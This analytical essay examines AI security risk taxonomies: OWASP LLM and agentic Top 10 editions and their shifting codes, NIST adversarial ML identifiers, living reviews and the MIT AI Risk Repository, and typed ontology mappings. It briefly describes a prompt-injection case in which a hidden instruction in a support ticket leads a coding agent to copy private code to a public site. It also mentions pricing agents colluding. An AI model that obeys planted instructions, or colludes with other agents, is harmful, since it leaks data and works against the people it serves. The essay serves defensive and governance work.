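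Some guides leave the edition year off the code. SecurityElites' *OWASP Top 10 LLM Vulnerabilities 2026* uses LLM06 for an incident in which Samsung engineers pasted secret source code into ChatGPT, which fits the 2023 meaning. Agentic AI Secured's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) mapped to tools* uses the same code for excessive agency, the 2025 meaning. Although both titles contain "2026", neither guide matches the 2026 edition, perhaps because both predate it. Someone who identified a risk with the first guide and chose a defence with the second would try to stop a data leak by limiting what an agent can do.

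Old editions also stay in circulation. Simpson's *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) taught the 2023–24 list two months after the 2026 edition came out. The guide mentions both later editions in a note, but its prompt injection section also draws on the 2025 document, so readers get a mixture of editions. CrowdStrike, a large security company, explains version 1.1 on a page that advertises its 2026 threat report.

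OWASP's own website added to the confusion. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that on both 5 and 12 August 2026 the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, though another page already offered the new one. Writing the name next to the code, as in "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency", gives readers a second way to catch mix-ups between editions.

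### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

Practitioners' votes alone decided the order of the earlier editions. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Software classifiers then sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail, Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software-security company. That left out 1,075 incidents, about 14 per cent.

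The vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. In its simplest form, such a method gives each risk i a score of

Sᵢ = 0.75Vᵢ + 0.25Rᵢ = Vᵢ + 0.25(Rᵢ − Vᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the risk's score in the vote and Rᵢ its score in the incident record, on the same scale. The incidents therefore move a risk by a quarter of the gap between the two scores. These invented scores out of 100 show the effect:

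| Risk | Vote | Record | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 90 | 37.5 |

Prompt injection stays first despite its low score in the incident record, and misinformation rises without reaching the top, as in the real list. There, prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list, and moved from ninth to seventh.

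The project's leaders attribute the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. The leaders attribute the gap for misinformation to changes in how people use models. A wrong answer used to mislead a reader, but now it can also trigger an action by other software. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

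Both explanations are plausible, but incident counts can't confirm them. The expected number of recorded incidents for a risk is roughly

Nᵢ = Aᵢ × sᵢ × pᵢ

where Aᵢ is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, sᵢ is the share of those that lead to harm, and pᵢ is the share of harmful cases that reach a database. The count for prompt injection could be low because attackers rarely try it (small A), because defences work (small s), or because victims don't notice or report it (small p). In the first case the voters are probably overestimating the risk. In the second, a company with weak defences is in more danger than the count suggests. In the third, the damage is already happening out of sight. The project could separate these cases by comparing companies with strong and weak defences, or by counting attempts that defences had blocked. Without such evidence, people could use a "defense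 effect" to defend any risk that ranks high in the vote and low in the record.

Misinformation may have the opposite bias. Users can notice many wrong answers themselves, and embarrassing ones make news, so a larger share probably reaches a database. The choice of databases matters too, since one that collects harms to the public will contain more misinformation than one that lists software flaws.

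Sorting incidents into categories adds another uncertainty. If a hidden instruction makes an agent delete files, the incident fits both prompt injection and excessive agency. A classifier that had to choose one would lower the count for the other.

According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one noisy year of data couldn't overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. Given these biases, a quarter is a reasonable weight for the incidents. The incidents are still a useful check on the vote, because voters who follow the same news and attend the same conferences may miss the same risks.

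### A second list for AI agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. The LLM list covers models that work as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that use tools, keep memory between sessions, and act on other systems. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes this as a division between the model layer and the execution layer.

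A separate list for agents is useful because it has room for memory poisoning and rogue agents, each of which would have displaced another entry in a single list of ten. It also let OWASP publish guidance on agents eight months before its next LLM edition was ready.

However, many systems need both lists, and the boundary between them is hard to apply. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a customer-support ticket, and a coding agent that reads the ticket copies private code to a public site. This incident counts as prompt injection and excessive agency on the LLM list, and as goal hijacking and tool misuse on the agentic list. The company must record all four entries or explain why it left some out. OWASP also mapped each incident to both lists when it reviewed eight from early 2026, according to the website Claw Times.

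The 2026 LLM list also covers agents at length. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, notes that the prompt injection entry gained much new material on agents. One of the entry's examples closely resembles the support-ticket attack. Excessive agency rose three places but gained little new text.

The dates also cause confusion. The agentic list has "2026" in its title, so from December 2025 to August 2026 the current lists were the 2025 LLM list and the 2026 agentic list. A contract that required tests against "the OWASP 2026 list" would have meant the agentic list in March, but could have meant either list in September.

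### NIST's editions and their codes

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* also comes in dated editions, under the report number AI 100-2. The 2025 edition replaced the 2023 one and expanded the literature review to more than 400 references, according to Kiribuchi and colleagues. The 2025 edition also introduced the identifiers, so readers can't confuse them with 2023 identifiers that meant something else.

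NIST's codes depend on how its report groups attacks, not on a ranking, so a change in priorities wouldn't change them. The report first separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI. It then sorts attacks by aim: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private data, misusing the system or compromising its supply chain.

Model poisoning fits several of these groups and has three codes. NISTAML.011 covers poisoning that makes a model unusable, NISTAML.026 covers poisoning that makes it give wrong results, and NISTAML.051 covers a model that someone tampered with before the user obtained it. Kiribuchi and colleagues argue that such overlaps make the taxonomy less useful to practitioners. A security team searching its incident reports for NISTAML.011 would miss a poisoned model filed under NISTAML.051.

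NIST gives some attacks a separate code for each aim, which can be useful, but it gives indirect prompt injection the same code under every aim. A reader therefore can't tell from the scheme whether a new attack with three aims will get one code or three.

Kiribuchi and colleagues solve the problem by classifying attacks by method and describing their effects separately, so model poisoning has a single type. This is a better basis for codes that people will cite, because the method identifies the attack and curators can add or change a separate label for its aim without giving the attack a new code.

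NIST's codes also lack a year. If any edition after 2025 gave NISTAML.026 a new meaning, readers would face the same confusion as with LLM06, and the code would have no year suffix to resolve it. A citation should therefore name the edition as well as the code.

### Out of date for most of its life

The main objection to dated editions is that they start to become outdated the day they are published. OWASP's 2025 LLM list remained the current edition for more than twenty months. During that time, MITRE added its entries on agents to ATLAS and moved to monthly releases, while the text of OWASP's list stayed the same.

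An edition's mappings to other frameworks also become outdated. The 2026 LLM list has an appendix that links its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and ATT&CK, and lists the version of each that it used. The links will therefore remain accurate for those versions. But ATT&CK gained its two prompt injection techniques in October 2026, so the appendix, which dates from August, can't include them.

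Defenders of editions reply that a ranked list is meant to raise awareness of the main risks, and that other resources can keep the full record. OWASP does this with its *AI Exchange*, a separate 384-page guide to AI security that contributors update continuously. The LLM list has also aged fairly well as a teaching aid. All ten subjects from 2025 are still in the 2026 edition, so a developer who learned the 2025 list in July 2026 learned the right subjects, though some in the wrong order or with too narrow a scope.

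The reply is weaker when companies use the list as a standard, and many do. The guide *OWASP LLM Top 10* points out that OWASP describes its documents as awareness material, but that auditors and large buyers treat them as a baseline. CyberSaint describes security teams using the two lists to test systems, choose controls and report risks to boards. A developer can still learn about a new attack elsewhere, but an auditor who checks only what is on the list will pass a system that nobody has tested against that attack.

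A contract can keep the benefits of an edition and reduce this risk. The hospital could require the supplier to test against the 2025 list, by name, and against a few newer attacks each year, which the hospital would choose from a source such as ATLAS. The supplier would know in advance how much testing it had to do, and the hospital wouldn't have to wait for the next edition to get newer attacks tested.

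## Continuous review of the literature: living reviews and the AI Risk Repository

A reader who can't find an attack on the OWASP list can't tell why it is missing. The voters may have ranked it eleventh, or nobody may have proposed it. MITRE's changelogs cover changes to entries, so they also omit proposals that the curators turned down.

Supporters of continuous literature review want a taxonomy to be based on a search that anyone can repeat. The researchers publish their search terms, their inclusion rules and a list of the documents they excluded. A reader who notices a missing attack can then check whether the search missed the paper, the researchers excluded it, or nobody had published one. If the search missed the paper, the search terms need improving. If the paper was wrongly excluded, the rules need changing, and if nobody had published one, new research is needed. Critics can correct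 one step and keep the rest, which is hard to do with a list based on a committee's judgement.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) had collected 65 taxonomies of AI risk by March 2025. Twenty-five of them do not describe their method in detail, and only eight explicitly define risk. Different authors also use a word like "privacy" for different harms, which readers are more likely to notice when the definitions are side by side.

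### How a living review works

Living systematic reviews come from medicine, where results usually take 2.5 to 6.5 years to get from a study into a published review (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026, *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*). Within two years of publication, 23 per cent of reviews are missing evidence that could change their conclusions. Living reviews are updated continually to prevent this. Cochrane (2019), which publishes reviews of health research, recommends them only when the question matters to decision-makers, the existing evidence is uncertain, and new research is likely to change the answer.

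Suppose four researchers want to keep a taxonomy of attacks on AI assistants that read email. They would work like this:

1. Before searching, they publish a protocol with the question, the databases, the search terms and the rules for which papers qualify. This makes it harder to adjust the rules later to suit the results.
2. They run the same search on a schedule. Cochrane expects a search of the main databases every month.
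3. They screen the results, first by title and abstract and then by reading the full text of promising papers, and record why they rejected any of those.
4. They apply a trigger for updating, which they chose in advance. Cochrane allows a new version either whenever new evidence is likely to change the conclusions or at fixed intervals.
5. They publish each update as a numbered version that links to the previous one and lists the changes.
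6. When they meet a condition for stopping, such as the end of their funding, they publish a notice that the review is no longer living.

If the researchers publish a new version only when a paper describes an attack that fits no entry, users have fewer versions to check their mappings against. But if the taxonomy hasn't changed for a year, users may not know whether nothing new appeared or the researchers stopped looking. Cochrane therefore asks teams to tell readers, between versions, when they last searched and what they found.

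Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* that a team can narrow a review's scope without changing the original search, but has to change the search to widen it. If the four researchers decided to include assistants that browse the web, they would have to search the earlier years again with new terms. Reviews of AI are likely to need widening often, because developers keep releasing new kinds of system.

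### How the MIT team built its repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository applies a version of this method to other people's lists of risks. Slattery and colleagues registered a protocol in April 2024 and, on 4 April, searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a database of academic papers. A record had to contain a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and a word such as "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

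The team had 17,288 records, and two people screened 7,945 of them using software that learns from the screeners' decisions and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. Their conditions for stopping included finding nothing relevant in the last 50 records and having come across all four papers they already knew to be important. One of the four was still several thousand places down the queue, so they switched to a different ranking model, which put it in the first two records. They never looked at the other 9,343 records. Looking for known papers was a useful check, but the software may also have ranked a relevant paper they didn't know about too low.

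The researchers read 91 documents in full and included 43 in the first version. Database searches, the repeatable part of the process, found 21 of these, slightly less than half. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested the remaining nine.

Next, the team copied every category and subcategory of risk into a spreadsheet, with page numbers and the original wording. It then organised the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose a published framework, sort the data into it, examine whatever doesn't fit, and revise the framework until nearly everything does. This is quicker than inventing categories from scratch.

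The team needed two taxonomies because some of its sources classified the causes of harm and others classified the harms themselves. For causes, it started from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy of the ways an AI system can become dangerous, and revised it over three rounds. The resulting causal taxonomy has three factors:

| Factor | Options |
|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human, AI, other |
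| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, and every risk the team can code has exactly one. The risk that an attacker hides instructions in an email to make a company's assistant forward private files would count as human, intentional and after deployment. The "other" option keeps the scheme exhaustive, but the team coded 31 per cent of risks as "other" for intent, usually because the source didn't make the intention clear.

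To classify harms, the team began with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others, which had six areas. The risks that most often didn't fit concerned safety failures, attacks on AI systems, and competition or poor governance. The revised domain taxonomy had seven domains, such as "privacy and security" and "misinformation", divided into subdomains. The domains overlap. AI-written disinformation, for example, is both misinformation and malicious use. NIST would list such a case under several headings, but the MIT coder puts each risk only in the most relevant subdomain. This avoids double counting, though a reader who looks in the other plausible subdomain will miss the risk.

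These categories are much broader than those in ATLAS. Prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft could all fit the subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". Such a broad heading, like categories based on attackers' goals, will rarely need to change, but it gives a tester little guidance. The repository is therefore better for checking whether a company has overlooked a whole type of risk.

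### Four versions and a new subdomain

The table below shows how the MIT AI Risk Repository has grown. The additions are the rounded figures from its version history, and the last column shows additions per new document.

| Version | Date | Documents, total | Risks, total | Documents added | Risks added | Risks per new document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 | 43 | 777 | 18 |
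| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | over 1,000 | 13 | about 300 | 23 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 | 9 | about 600 | 67 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | over 1,700 | 9 | about 200 | 22 |

The total of 74 documents comes from adding the nine new ones to the previous 65. The version 4 announcement gives the new risk total at the top, but its standard project description further down still gives the version 3 figures of "over 1,600 risks" from 65 frameworks.

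After the first version, the team changed how it finds documents. Slattery and colleagues describe later additions as the result of "ongoing expert consultation", in which authors, other experts and members of the public suggest documents. Between May 2024 and March 2025, they received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) says that the team keeps a public record of which documents it includes and excludes, and that a single author extracts and codes the risks in each update.

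This weakens the main argument for the method. Readers can still see what the team accepted and rejected, but they can't tell whether a document is missing because it didn't exist or because nobody suggested it. Cochrane's definition of a living review requires continual searching, so under that definition the repository is a systematic review followed by updates from suggestions. Repeating the 2024 search every year would restore much of the benefit, and the team already has the search terms and a trained screening procedure.

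Experts can suggest a report that uses none of the search terms. The 2024 search missed some relevant work, including a 2018 review of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence that was added that December. Searches miss work in medicine too. Natarajan and colleagues describe a long COVID project that used three search strategies, and only about a quarter of the trials turned up in all three. A living review therefore needs both searches and expert suggestions, and should label each document with the method that found it.

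Version 3 also added a 24th subdomain, "Multi-agent risks", to the domain taxonomy. It covers harm that arises when AI systems interact, for example when two companies' pricing agents learn to keep prices high together, or when one agent's mistake spreads through a chain of others. The team had said that new documents could lead it to revise its categories, by the same process of examining whatever didn't fit.

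The new subdomain overlaps with older ones. Before 2025, a coder could have put collusion between AI systems under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or under "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks" if it gave attackers a way in. Such risks may now fit the new subdomain better, but they keep their original classification until someone reviews them again.

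In version 3, multi-agent risks made up 3 per cent of all risks and came from 5 per cent of documents, or about three of the 65. The small number of sources could mean that the team coded new documents into the subdomain without moving many older risks there, or that earlier authors wrote little on the subject. If older risks that belong there haven't been moved, someone who filters for multi-agent risks will miss some, and a comparison between versions 2 and 3 will exaggerate how new the subject is.

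*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) gives medical researchers a checklist of what a living review should report. Under one item, authors should describe any change in their methods and say whether they applied it to studies already in the review. At a minute each, one person could have reread the thousand or so risks in version 2 and applied the new subdomain in about 17 hours, and searching for words such as "agents" and "collusion" would have shortened the job. Recoding the old risks matters more now that the same team also sorts laws and standards into these subdomains.

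### How living reviews have fared

Many living reviews stop soon after they start. *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined the 25 that Cochrane published about COVID-19. As of June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Six reviews had a fixed schedule, and only one kept to it.

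De Silva and colleagues then compared 16 of the reviews with a separate, well-maintained list of trials. Of 241 relevant trials, the reviews had dealt with 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment, which left 119 missing. Most of these had appeared after the latest version of the review. The reviewers blamed slow editing, lost funding, fading commitment and the burden of screening. One of them concluded that "every living systematic review is just a review that's updated here and there".

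Several reviewers justified not updating their reviews by saying that their conclusions were still correct. This can be true in medicine, where a tenth trial of a drug often confirms the first nine. It is a weaker justification for a threat taxonomy, because one paper describing a new kind of attack is enough to make the taxonomy incomplete. Even in medicine, readers could rarely check the reviewers' claim, because only one of the 20 reviews that were still supposed to be living gave them a way to see evidence found after publication.

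The problem extends beyond Cochrane. Heron and colleagues found that only 34 of 97 living reviews on COVID-19 had a published update. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (Akl, El Khoury and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 76 living reviews, most of them on clinical subjects. The median number of versions was two, although one review had 19. None of the latest versions included a notice that the review had ended.

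The survey also measured how late updates were. Under its protocol, *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews* (Khamis, Kahale and colleagues, 2019), a review loses its living status if no update appears within three times the planned interval. Only 19 reviews had both a planned interval and an update to measure, and eight of them (42 per cent) had passed that limit. Where updates did appear, the typical gap was only 12 per cent longer than planned. Living reviews therefore seem more likely to stop than to slow down, and readers who have seen several punctual updates may not realise that a review has stopped.

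Khamis and colleagues planned to update their survey every six months, but the version published in 2023 covered reviews only up to April 2021. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2025 update that covers 168 reviews. Even specialists in the method found it hard to keep to such a schedule.

The work of keeping a living review current varies widely. Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, followed six pilot projects, whose teams screened between three and 300 records a month. Each team's authors spent a combined five minutes to 32 hours a month, and specialists in literature searching spent up to six more hours. AI security is near the top of the screening range, since the search Vassilev cited for preprints on attacks against machine learning works out at about 260 a month.

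Workloads can also grow quickly. Heron and colleagues reviewed studies of people who caught COVID-19 without symptoms. Their first search, in March 2020, produced 89 records to screen, and their February 2021 search produced 4,213. The core team of seven couldn't cope and recruited 20 volunteers, who each agreed to work at least three hours a month. Language models can now do some of the screening, but somebody still has to decide how a new paper affects the taxonomy.

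With enough support, a living review can last. The Pan American Health Organization's review of COVID-19 treatments went through 48 updates and grew from 44 studies to 924 trials, according to Natarajan and colleagues. The organization had a continuing need for the answers, whereas several of the Cochrane reviewers had to fit the work around other jobs.

By these standards the AI Risk Repository has done fairly well, with three updates in its first 16 months, more than most living reviews ever get. However, the team planned to publish an update every quarter of 2025 and published only two that year. In August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, still listed the December 2025 version as the latest. If the quarterly plan had continued into 2026, the repository would by then have been about a month from the limit at which Khamis and colleagues stop counting a review as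 living.

A published protocol helps readers check a living review only if the team keeps recording what it did. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* (Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 updates of living reviews. In 23 per cent of them, the researchers gave no numbers for the search results, so readers couldn't tell how many records the team had found or rejected.

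Deciding when to stop updating a review will be harder for AI threats than for most medical questions. Murad, Wang and colleagues, in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, start from the fact that nobody can update a review forever. Heron and colleagues planned to stop when their estimates had settled or the question no longer mattered. A threat taxonomy won't settle while attackers keep inventing new attacks, so its maintainers are more likely to stop because they run out of money or staff. They could prepare for this by printing an expiry date on every version, such as "treat as unmaintained after June 2027 unless a newer version exists", so that readers are warned even if nobody is left to write a retirement notice.

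### Late additions and shared blind spots

Because the repository is built from existing frameworks, it can't include a risk that none of them mentions, however carefully the team searches. *Who Governs the Machine?* pointed out that the repository has no main category for identity governance. This gap may come from the frameworks, since authors who focus on AI models may overlook accounts.

Delays add up in the same way. Suppose it takes A months for a new attack to appear in a framework, the team looks for new frameworks every T months, and each update takes P months to prepare. A framework published at a random time waits half an interval on average before the team finds it, so the total delay is

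D = A + T/2 + P

Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews typically went about 6.5 months between searches and took five months from search to publication. At that pace, a new framework would wait an average of just over three months for the next search and five more for publication, a little over eight months in total. Before that, someone has to notice the attack and write a framework that includes it, which adds more time. A security team can't wait that long for news of an attack that criminals already use.

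The repository's actual delays have sometimes been longer. Of the nine documents added in December 2025, four dated from that year, four from 2024 and one from 2023. The oldest, a prominent paper that the British government wrote for its AI Safety Summit, took about two years to be added.

The team's rules also exclude some of the most detailed work. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that were not in English and those about a single sector, a single category of risk or a very specific AI tool. They added the rule against single categories after registering the review protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. A catalogue as narrow as *MCP-38*, which covers a single protocol, would probably be excluded, although new attacks on AI agents often appear first in such catalogues.

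The starting frameworks may also have had an influence, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that an existing framework creates a particular "lens" through which researchers see the data. The domain taxonomy grew out of one for language models, so it may suit robots or networks of agents less well. The team tried to limit this by coding each risk from its author's exact words and by changing the framework when risks didn't fit. The addition of a multi-agent subdomain suggests that the second safeguard works, at least once there are enough documents on a subject.

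The maintainers reply that the repository makes gaps visible. For example, only 3 per cent of the documents in version 3 discuss the welfare and rights of AI systems, which Slattery and colleagues say need more research. They left out specialised documents because they were interested in broad classifications, and they suggest that others use the repository to develop narrower ones.

That reply works for risks that somebody has written about, however briefly, but not for a risk that appears in no framework, because a risk everyone has missed looks the same as one that doesn't exist. Incident reports can fill some of these gaps. Two of the documents added in December 2025 contain taxonomies built from incidents, one from 499 reports of generative AI failures and the other, by MITRE, from 135 incidents involving chatbots. Documents like these add harms that authors working only from earlier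 papers might never have considered.

### Why 1,700 rows aren't 1,700 risks

A database can grow without covering more risks. Slattery and colleagues gave categories and subcategories separate rows, so a document with a heading for privacy risks and a subheading for leaks of private information adds two rows. They also included three overlapping taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a risk that appears in all three has at least three rows.

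If the database has N rows and each distinct risk appears m times on average, the number of distinct risks is

R = N / m

Nobody has published a value for m, the average number of rows per distinct risk. If it were 4, the 1,612 rows in version 3 would describe about 400 different risks. A new document that repeated ten well-known risks would add ten rows to N without adding any distinct risks to R.

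The total also depends on how finely authors divide their subjects. The nine documents added in April 2025 contributed about 67 risks each, three times as many as documents added in the previous or next update. This probably reflects more detailed documents, so it is a poor measure of how many new dangers researchers had found that winter. In version 3, the team discarded 87 rows that didn't fit its definition of risk, and another 135 had too little information for the causal taxonomy, which left 1,390.

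A risk's share of the rows can mislead for the same reason. Unfair discrimination is discussed in 63 per cent of the documents and exposure to toxic content in only 33 per cent, yet toxic content accounts for more of the rows (8 per cent, against 6 per cent for discrimination). Writers on toxic content seem to divide it into more types. The share of documents is the better measure of how widely people recognise a risk, and Slattery and colleagues publish both figures.

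The maintainers kept every row to record risks as the original authors presented them. Merging two rows called "privacy" would require judging that both authors meant the same thing, and often they didn't. Separate rows also let a user compare how different sources describe a similar risk, and check each description against the page it came from. These are good reasons to keep the rows, but they don't justify treating the number of rows as a count of risks.

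The team could keep every row and handle duplicates by giving rows that describe the same risk a shared label. Users who disagreed with a label could ignore it, because the original wording would still be there. With each update, the team could then publish the number of new rows that describe a risk the database didn't already have. A company checking its own list for gaps would learn more from that number than from the total.

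## Linking many taxonomies instead of maintaining one: ontologies and typed mappings

By December 2025 the MIT team had collected 74 documents that classify AI risks, and authors keep writing more. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, complains of a "Tower of Babel" in which engineers, lawyers and company boards describe AI risks in different terms. To address this, Huwyler proposes another taxonomy, with nine domains and 53 sub-threats.

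Supporters of linked ontologies expect several taxonomies to remain in use because people need them for different jobs. A detection engineer needs the detail of ATLAS, a trainer needs a list of ten headings, and a compliance officer needs categories that match a law. Whichever taxonomies survive, people will need to know how entries in one relate to entries in another. An ontology records those relations in formal statements that software can read, such as "indirect prompt injection is a kind of prompt injection". With good enough records, a company that had mapped 200 tests to ATLAS could work out which OWASP risks they address without rereading the tests.

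### Rules from medical vocabularies

Developers of medical software faced this problem decades earlier. *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) describes an attempt to pass patient data automatically from a record system to a program that suggests diagnoses. The main obstacle was that the two systems used different vocabularies, even though the same developers had built both. The paper lists twelve requirements for a vocabulary that many systems can share. Editors of SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for patient records, still learn these requirements, according to SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, a training guide based on the January 2026 edition of its editorial rules. Four of the twelve matter most for keeping mappings valid.

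The meaning of a concept must never change. Curators may rename a concept or mark it as inactive, but they may not delete it or use it for something else. For example, they can rename "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker" when they add another kind of pacemaker. They can't rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C", because a patient who received the older diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C.

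Identifiers should carry no meaning. If the number 1280 places a concept under concept 1200, curators can't move the concept without changing its code. A concept with two parents has no correct code. For example, hepatorenal syndrome, which is kidney failure in people with severe liver disease, belongs under both kidney disease and liver disease. OWASP's rank numbers and ATT&CK's sub-technique codes break this rule.

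Curators must also record what they changed and why. Cimino accepts additions, refinements and the retirement of obsolete concepts as good reasons for a change, but rejects the reuse of old codes. OWASP has reused LLM06 for three different meanings.

The last of the four rules bans catch-all entries such as "not elsewhere classified". Such an entry can be defined only by what the other entries leave out. If U is the set of all attacks within a taxonomy's scope and E₁ to Eₖ are its specific entries, then

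Other = U \ (E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₖ)

where the backslash means "except for". When curators add an entry Eₖ₊₁, the catch-all shrinks:

Other (new) = Other (old) \ Eₖ₊₁

Suppose a company files 40 incidents under "other attacks" in 2025. In 25 of them, attackers planted false memories in an AI assistant, and in the other 15 they tampered with the descriptions of its tools. The taxonomy's curators then add an entry for memory poisoning, and the same 40 incidents happen again in 2026. The company now files only 15 under "other attacks", so its chart shows a 62.5 per cent fall in that category although nothing has improved. If the company had also mapped a filter for planted memories to "other attacks" in 2025, that mapping would now be wrong, even though the entry's code and wording hadn't changed.

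Curators can avoid this by filing an unfamiliar attack under a broader parent, such as "attacks on AI agents", whose meaning doesn't depend on the entries below it. SNOMED CT's editors did something similar when they replaced "Other disorder of the neurohypophysis, NEC" with "Disorder of posterior pituitary", which covers the same part of the body without excluding disorders classified elsewhere. Old records remain true under the new code, though less specific.

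### How ontologies retire an entry

OWL, the standard language for writing ontologies on the web, lets each ontology have one address that always leads to the latest version and another that permanently leads to a particular version. A security team that wants current definitions can link to the first, and an auditor who needs last year's text can link to the second. OWASP's year suffixes similarly distinguish versions of single entries.

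Biologists have gone further and agreed on rules for the meaning of each term. The OBO Foundry, a community that maintains ontologies in biology and medicine, announced a new principle on this in June 2025 (OBO Foundry newsletter). *Stability of Term Meaning (principle 19)* requires curators to create a new term with a new identifier if they want to change which things a term refers to. They can still correct grammar or clarify a definition, and new examples don't count as a change. If biologists discover 2,000 more phosphoproteins, "phosphoprotein" still means the same thing. By the same reasoning, a hidden instruction in a calendar invitation is another example of indirect prompt injection and doesn't change the term's meaning.

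To retire a term, the curators mark it as obsolete, add the word "obsolete" to its name and remove its logical links to other terms. They keep the old definition so that people can still interpret old data. They should also name an exact replacement with a "replaced by" link, or list inexact candidates with "consider" links. Cell Ontology's *Keep terms up-to-date* says that software can safely follow a "replaced by" link, but a person needs to choose among the "consider" candidates.

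This rule would make redefinitions in a threat taxonomy easy to notice. If the curators who narrowed "Plugin misuse" in the opening example had followed it, they would have given the narrower entry a new code and marked the old one obsolete, so the company would have seen that it had to check its tests. But the rule would create extra work for everyone whose mappings were still correct. Curators also have to decide what counts as a minor change, which OBO Foundry leaves to their judgement case by case.

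SNOMED CT has the most detailed system of links for retired entries. Hospitals can't discard old codes, because patient records are legal documents and a patient whose code disappears from a search might miss follow-up care. SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets* lists the types of link between inactive and active concepts, and its *Draft Editorial Guidance* explains what users must do for each. The table applies five of these link types to invented threat entries.

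| Link | Invented example | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Same as | "Prompt hijacking" duplicates "prompt injection" | Nothing |
| Replaced by | "Plugin compromise" gives way to the similar but broader "tool misuse" | Check the replacement and choose another if it fits better |
| Possibly equivalent to | "Model attack" could mean theft or tampering | Decide which one each record meant |
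| Partially equivalent to | "Data theft and deletion" becomes two entries | Use both entries for every record |
| Possibly replaced by | Research divides an outdated entry into several new ones, none an exact match | Choose the closest for each record |

The distinction between the third and fourth rows would help after a threat taxonomy splits an entry, because it shows whether each old test belongs under one of the new entries or under all of them. MITRE's revoked-by link doesn't make this distinction.

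SNOMED CT's editors also have rules for when a retired entry's replacement is itself retired. According to SNOMED International's *Outdated Concept*, if B replaced A, and B is possibly equivalent to C or D, then A is possibly equivalent to C or D. One uncertain link makes the whole chain uncertain, so software should stop and ask a person.

Even these systems' links need translating, because the systems define "replaced by" differently. In the biological ontologies it means that the new term is an exact replacement, while in SNOMED CT it means that the new concept is close but not equivalent. A program that treated SNOMED CT's "replaced by" links as exact replacements would move records automatically when a person should have checked them.

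### Recording how two entries relate

Links between different taxonomies can be made with the same care. In NIST's guidance on mapping, *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) criticise tables that show only that two items are related. Readers can't tell whether the items are equivalent, overlap or depend on each other, so they have to read both documents anyway. One of NIST's solutions is to label each link with one of five relations from set theory.

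If A and B are the sets of attacks that two entries cover, the relation determines what a company can carry over from one to the other:

| Relation | In symbols | Does a test that fits A also fit B? | Does a complete defence against A cover all of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | A = B | Yes | Yes |
| A is narrower | A ⊂ B | Yes | No |
| A is broader | A ⊃ B | Perhaps | Yes |
| Overlapping | Some attacks in common, and some only in each | Perhaps | No |
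| Unrelated | A ∩ B = ∅ | No | No |

When one entry is narrower than another, a test for the narrower entry also fits the broader one, but a defence against the narrower entry doesn't fully cover the broader one. For example, the ATLAS entry "Indirect" is narrower than OWASP's "Prompt Injection". A test that hides an instruction in a web page fits both entries. But a company that has completely solved indirect injection hasn't covered the OWASP entry, because users can still type malicious instructions directly. An untyped link doesn't record which entry is narrower, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the defence covers both.

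A crosswalk that marked LLM07:2025 as narrower than LLM08:2026 would also have shown the company that its chatbot tests, which checked only for system prompt leaks, did not cover all of the 2026 category.

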